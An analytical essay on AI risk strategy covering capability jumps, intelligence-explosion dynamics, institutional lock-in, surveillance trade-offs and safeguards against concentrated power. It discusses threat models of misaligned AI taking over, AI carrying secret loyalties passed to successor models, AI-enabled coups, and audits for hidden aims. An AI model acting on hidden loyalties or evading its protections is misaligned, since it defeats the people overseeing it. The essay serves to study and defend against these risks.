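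The last of these can make a large difference. If the AI devotes its whole 1% to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total effort. Christiano thinks this mostly won't be a big problem, because people's other wants are largely compatible with defending themselves. He is less sure about threats, which he can imagine being a big problem.

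A critic in the discussion of the post argued that safety conflicts with competitiveness, because an aligned AI that respects its user's mistaken instructions will do worse than a misaligned AI with nobody to obey. Christiano replied that he had in mind broader wishes, such as making money while keeping the user in control of it, and that the AI could pursue these as skilfully as any rival. That may answer the objection about mistakes, but requiring a person's approval for each step would still slow the defenders down.

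After a capability jump, holding 99% of the world's chips would not help people copy a strategy that only the misaligned AI is intelligent enough to find. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore most reassuring about a small covert project in a world where the strongest AIs are aligned, which Plan A tries to bring about, and much less reassuring when a leading developer's newest system is misaligned. Because the argument relies on aligned AI, it can't show that institutions and defences would be enough without alignment.

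### Holding for one stage at a time

Early protections might never need to withstand a superintelligence. In Carlsmith's safety feedback loop, they only have to hold against the next generation of AI, which then helps people build stronger protections. An inspector that a superintelligence could easily fool may still be good enough to inspect the systems of the next two years.

This answers the first premise of the bypass argument, because people would test each set of protections against AI close in capability to the AI it has to control. But every stage has to succeed. If there are five stages and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 77%. A capability jump is dangerous because it skips stages, so protections designed for the next generation of AI have to hold against a much more capable one.

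Carlsmith also expects the process to enter a "spicy zone", in which AI could take over and people depend on its motives to prevent that. Protections would still help there by leaving the AI fewer and harder routes to power, or by making a takeover depend on many AIs cooperating. But people would also need to have made enough progress on alignment before entering that zone. The reply therefore works best as a claim about how much time institutions and defences can provide for alignment research.

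Even a short time might be useful for safety research. One participant in an online debate imagined AIs that outperform top human experts and work about 50 times as fast as humans. If a fifth of their effort went to safety, they could do as much safety research in two months as 10,000 top experts would in about eight years. The participant assumed that these AIs were already well aligned. The other side thought this assumed away much of the problem, and expected safety research to stay at a disadvantage however capable AI became. The figures also apply only to work that AIs can do on computers, so a parliament or an electricity company would still have just two months.

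Restraint is a more direct answer to a capability jump because it can prevent one. Plan A would stretch the time between expert-level AI and superintelligence from two months to roughly five years.

How well restraint works depends on where the jump comes from. If it needs a much larger training run, a limit on compute can stop it. If AIs produce it by doing research, regulators can restrict the chips available for experiments, or impose a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one. The hardest case is a new idea that gets far more from existing chips, because a limit on compute would do little to stop someone from having it, and a large stock of chips would make its effects bigger.

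Amadori supports using weaker AIs to help monitor international agreements, but only if governments set this up before AI becomes too strong. He is sceptical of plans in which AIs make and enforce their own deals, because AIs doing this would already be superhuman or running much of the world. He also expects that a superpower would commit acts of war if it believed it was about to lose the AI race. If he is right, the expectation of a capability jump could destroy an agreement before any jump took place.

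### Signs of a jump in 2026

Broad measures of AI capability rose quickly but fairly steadily in 2026. The leading score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

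Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. This test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in early September. On the same September day, Astra scored 99.9% with different supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI. The gap between the two September scores shows that supporting software can affect a model's score as much as months of progress.

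The leap in scores may reflect steadier progress than it suggests, because percentages rise slowly near zero and quickly in the middle even when the odds of success grow at a constant rate. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, rising roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three scores from different models are limited evidence, and developers may have prepared for the test once they had seen it. But an ability can improve at a constant rate and still go from useless to useful within half a year.

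Protections often fail once a capability passes a threshold. If a model's odds of breaking into a hospital network tripled every month, the hospital would see almost no successful attacks for a long time and then a great many. A smooth line on Epoch AI's index does not rule this out, because the index averages over many skills and a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed increase in danger. ARC-AGI-3 can reveal a sudden gain in one skill, but it doesn't show that AI has improved as much at everything else.

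A capability jump in the most advanced models might also be hard to detect. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks.

AI companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. It later said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of progress.

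The speed of a job does not rise in proportion to the share of it that AI does. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast with a share of 26%, twice as fast with 50%, 10 times as fast with 90% and 100 times as fast with 99%. Real gains would be smaller, since AI needs time and computing power too. The pattern still suggests that a steady rise in automation could have a modest effect for years and a very large one near the end.

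The last part may also be the hardest to automate. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot settle the question, though they suggest that agents that can write most of the code are still some way from doing most of the research.

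Full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI more efficient by r doublings. More efficient AIs amount to a larger research workforce. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. After a first doubling of six months, the next four take about 11 months in total. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the feedback loop fades. A shortage of chips for experiments makes the fading more likely, which is another reason to control compute.

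Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Even the smaller of these jumps would leave little time to build new institutions.

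In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on the danger of a jump in AI capabilities. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and two prominent critics of the industry, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. But these extrapolations assume that the trend will continue, and a system that completes such projects might still depend on people to choose the right ones.

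MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify emergency measures. Anthropic's 26% is not such a measure, because AI can lead a task without replacing the people who would have done it. A regulator using such a trigger would need one definition for all the companies, and independent raters. It would also have to set the trigger well below half the work if its response, such as restricting the chips used for research, would take months to put into effect.

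## Concentrated power and permanent institutions

An agency that could restrict AI chips worldwide at the start of a capability jump would need a great deal of power before the emergency began. Whoever ran the agency might keep that power afterwards. Enforcement that survives a change of government makes a bad regime hard to remove for the same reason it makes a good treaty hard to break.

### How an institution could become permanent

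Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors changed their minds, soldiers disobeyed or a stronger country invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human mental work could remove most of these causes. They think an institution run by such AI could pursue its original aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the main economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim that such lock-in is technically possible, not that it will happen.

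The institution would first need a faithful record of its aims. A written constitution isn't enough, because later readers can reinterpret it. One proposal is to store whole minds, such as computer emulations of the founders' brains, and consult them about new cases. The founders might still have disliked some of the answers, since nobody can check how they would have judged a situation they never imagined. They would consider that a failure, but the institution could be just as permanent while pursuing a distorted version of their aims.

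Next, the record has to survive damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and the institution compares all the copies annually and restores any that differ from the majority. It loses the original only if most copies are corrupted in the same year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average, five copies about 100,000 years, and 15 copies more than a trillion. Annual repair therefore protects very well against random faults, but the calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If one flaw or one saboteur had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the average would fall to about 10,000 years with either five or 15 copies.

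The institution must also enforce its rules. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the elite troops they were counting on refused and the coup collapsed. AI soldiers and officials that always obeyed would remove this check. But they would have to be reliably aligned with the institution, or their own aims might become permanent instead.

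Finally, lock-in requires that no stronger outsider remains who could overthrow the institution. This condition connects lock-in most directly with restraint, because a worldwide agreement against rival AI projects would also suppress possible challengers. If several blocs kept comparable AI, one could still be conquered or outcompeted, though the blocs might also agree to preserve each other.

Karnofsky had earlier made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth report. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but its evidence is still theoretical because nobody has run an institution with AI of this kind.

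A government or agency that used early transformative AI to stay in control for ten years could still be in control when superintelligence arrived, and then use the superintelligence to make its position permanent. Early transformative AI might therefore help make a regime permanent, even though it probably couldn't keep one in power for millions of years by itself.

### Why restraint tends to centralise AI

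Some kinds of restraint don't concentrate power. A company that drops out of the AI race gains no control over anyone, and a national regulator can approve AI without building any. Carlsmith worries much more about restraint between countries, because without a neutral regulator above them, the countries that approve new systems may end up controlling those systems too.

Countries might merge their AI work into one international project, which would solve the problem of sharing secrets with inspectors. But whoever controlled that project would control the world's most capable AI. Alternatively, one country could gain overwhelming military power, perhaps with AI, and impose limits on the rest. Carlsmith counts this second kind of plan among his central concerns, even when the dominant power is a democracy or a coalition of democracies.

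Amodei proposed something similar in 2024. Under his "entente" strategy, democracies would secure their chip supply, advance quickly and block their rivals' access to key equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that cooperated. Carlsmith notes that the same coalition could also enforce safety limits, though loss of control was not Amodei's main subject. This approach would avoid having to trust the Chinese government, but everyone outside the coalition would have to trust its leaders, including those elected in the future.

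Restraint could also move influence from companies to governments, especially to armed forces, a side effect Bostrom discusses. Many people would welcome this because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, though it is less attractive if the government is preparing to stop holding fair elections.

### Watching chips or watching people

Some protections would also require governments to watch their own citizens. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that humanity is exposed to dangerous technology because states cannot prevent serious crimes by individuals and small groups with extremely high reliability, and because countries cannot reliably solve the gravest global problems when their vital interests conflict.

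Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition". His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people had already left that condition. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

The policing would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home and one person in a million wanted to use one. That would be about 8,000 people, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

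Bostrom's most notorious example is a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. The student newspaper Cherwell says he suggested implementing this, though it also quotes him acknowledging "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". A reader commenting on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* took the passage as an extreme hypothetical, but thought Bostrom should reconsider it before publication.

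The same confusion came up in the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom calls protection from disaster a "considerable reason" for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true, and then discusses the drawbacks. The essay's author conceded that Bostrom was giving one reason among several, not an overall verdict. So Bostrom accepts that survival may require heavy surveillance, but leaves open whether that would justify it.

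*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The first objection is good for homemade bombs but weaker for AI, since a developer could lose control of a system without wishing anyone harm. The second supports restraint, but enforcing restraint would itself require some surveillance.

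How much surveillance is needed depends on what the authorities have to watch. As long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips, inspectors can watch factories and data centres and leave most people alone. To police algorithmic research, they would have to watch people. Carlsmith thinks it would take much scarier surveillance to be highly confident that no illicit research was happening than to control chips, even with AI to protect privacy.

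Suppose, for example, that a million people have the skills for such research, 1,000 of them are doing it secretly, and a monitoring system judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 990 of the 1,000, along with 9,990 innocent people. Investigators would have to look through the private messages of everyone flagged, and a government that wanted to harass its critics would have an excuse. An agreement that limits only compute avoids most of these problems.

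### Seizing power with fewer people

Treaty enforcement is one of several ways a small group could come to control very capable AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what the group might do next. Finnveden also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so the two works are not independent support for each other.

Their starting point is that a coup has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. AI could replace the helpers, and the three authors see three main ways for this to go wrong:

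- A head of state or chief executive openly deploys AI that obeys only them, in place of soldiers and officials who answer to the law.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI that others then adopt. If that AI helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it before anyone else can respond.

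An agency enforcing a halt could meet the third condition by design. If it used advanced AI to find and disable covert projects, and nobody else was allowed comparable AI, its leaders would have much of what they would need to seize power.

A coup of this kind would also raise the risk from misaligned AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they could hardly ask other people to supervise it. Protecting against coups therefore also gives some protection against loss of control.

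### The authoritarian advantage

Restraint could also help existing autocracies. Carlsmith describes how democracies might lose a lead in AI by regulating their companies while authoritarian states don't, or by agreeing to an international pause that gives those states time to catch up. Sharing technical secrets for joint safety approvals would help them catch up faster. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could reach superintelligence first and gain lasting military and economic dominance.

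An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but autocracies would probably find it easier to cheat. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison and might find nobody willing to publish the story. Compliance with the same rules would then be uneven unless the technical checks were good enough to work without whistleblowers.

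Carlsmith thinks people working on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Some assume that no dictatorship could be remotely as bad as extinction. Others assume that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it. He is sceptical that either assumption justifies ignoring permanent authoritarianism. The second assumption also fits badly with a plan to make superintelligence safe during the pause, because if the plan works, somebody will control it.

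That doesn't make racing the better choice for a democracy. Winning helps only if the winner keeps control of its AI and remains a democracy, and a rushed secret project makes both less likely.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

The most basic safeguard is to separate the body that approves AI from the organisations that own it. An approver with no powerful AI of its own can stop a project but can't use it to take over. It may still abuse its position, for example by approving only companies whose owners support the government. The separation is also lost if a government licenses AI companies while buying their most capable models for its army. Separation is harder between countries because there is no neutral approver.

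Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies. If three bodies each had a 10% chance of falling under one faction's control, and all three had to consent to an emergency measure, the chance of the faction controlling all three would be 0.1%. This assumes the bodies are independent, which they may not be. If all three relied on the same AI adviser, and that adviser had a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the faction, the risk would be at least 5%. Each body would need its own staff and preferably a different model. Requiring consent from all three also lets any one of them block an urgently needed measure.

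He also mentions sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, but experience with them is discouraging. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then renewed them repeatedly, and the best known, which covered business records, lapsed only in March 2020. Lawmakers rarely want to risk letting a security measure end just before a disaster.

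If a sunset clause ended a whole agreement on AI restraint on a set date, it could release a compute overhang, with developers suddenly free to train on all the computing power that had built up under the agreement. It would be safer to set expiry dates for emergency powers and officials' terms of office, and to keep the limit on training until the parties agree to change it.

Plan A relies partly on published research to expose hidden loyalties. This works only while the research is published in full and somebody can punish the developer for a suspicious result. A leader about to seize power could stop publishing. The halt would be a warning, but it might come too late to act on.

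Auditors could also examine AI systems directly for hidden loyalties. *Here Are The Pathways* describes this as a highly neglected field with little empirical work. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and could not see its internal workings or training data. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but a company or a rival state would be least willing to give that access to outside inspectors. A loyalty that a skilled engineer designed to escape an audit could also be harder to find than an aim that researchers planted for an exercise.

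In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that no single government could seize everything at once. However, this would give inspectors more places to check, and wide access to dangerous AI would weaken the restraint that inspections are meant to protect. Sharing access among several governments, courts and independent auditors seems a better compromise than releasing the most dangerous models to everyone.

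The most drastic safeguard is Plan A's handover of nuclear weapons to aligned AIs, which might well prevent a coup. But AIs reliable enough to refuse every future dictator could presumably also refuse a future parliament that wanted the weapons back. Whoever wrote the AIs' instructions would then have made a permanent decision for everybody else.

### A race concentrates power too

Without restraint, power would become less evenly spread. If one company led its nearest rival by three months when AI research began moving ten times faster, its lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The company's leaders, or a government that took the company over, might then have AI that nobody else could match. The race would also give them a reason to work in secret and skip the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty.

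A slowdown could give courts, parliaments and other countries time to prepare checks on that power. Carlsmith points out that even governments unconvinced by the danger of misaligned AI might join an agreement to stop one nation from trying to gain military supremacy. But he warns people mainly concerned with alignment not to assume that extra time also helps with concentrated power. Technical knowledge about safety seldom gets worse during a pause, but a government can easily use the pause to entrench its power.

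The choice depends on how much restraint raises the risk of permanent dictatorship and how bad that dictatorship would be. In the worked example from the first section, restraint cut the risk from misaligned AI from 27% to 13.5%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of permanent dictatorship is 10% with a race and 20% with restraint. Restraint then removes 13.5 percentage points of one risk and adds 10 of the other, so it is the better choice even for someone who thinks the dictatorship would be as bad as losing control to AI. If restraint raised the risk of dictatorship to 30%, it would be better only for someone who thought the dictatorship less than about two-thirds as bad as losing control.

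No one has good estimates of these probabilities, and they would differ greatly between kinds of restraint. A single worldwide project with its own AI police might add a great deal to the risk of dictatorship, while a compute limit that several countries enforce, with no shared AI project and no monitoring of private research, might add very little. But the compute limit would probably fail sooner, leaving governments that choose it less time to make superintelligence safe.
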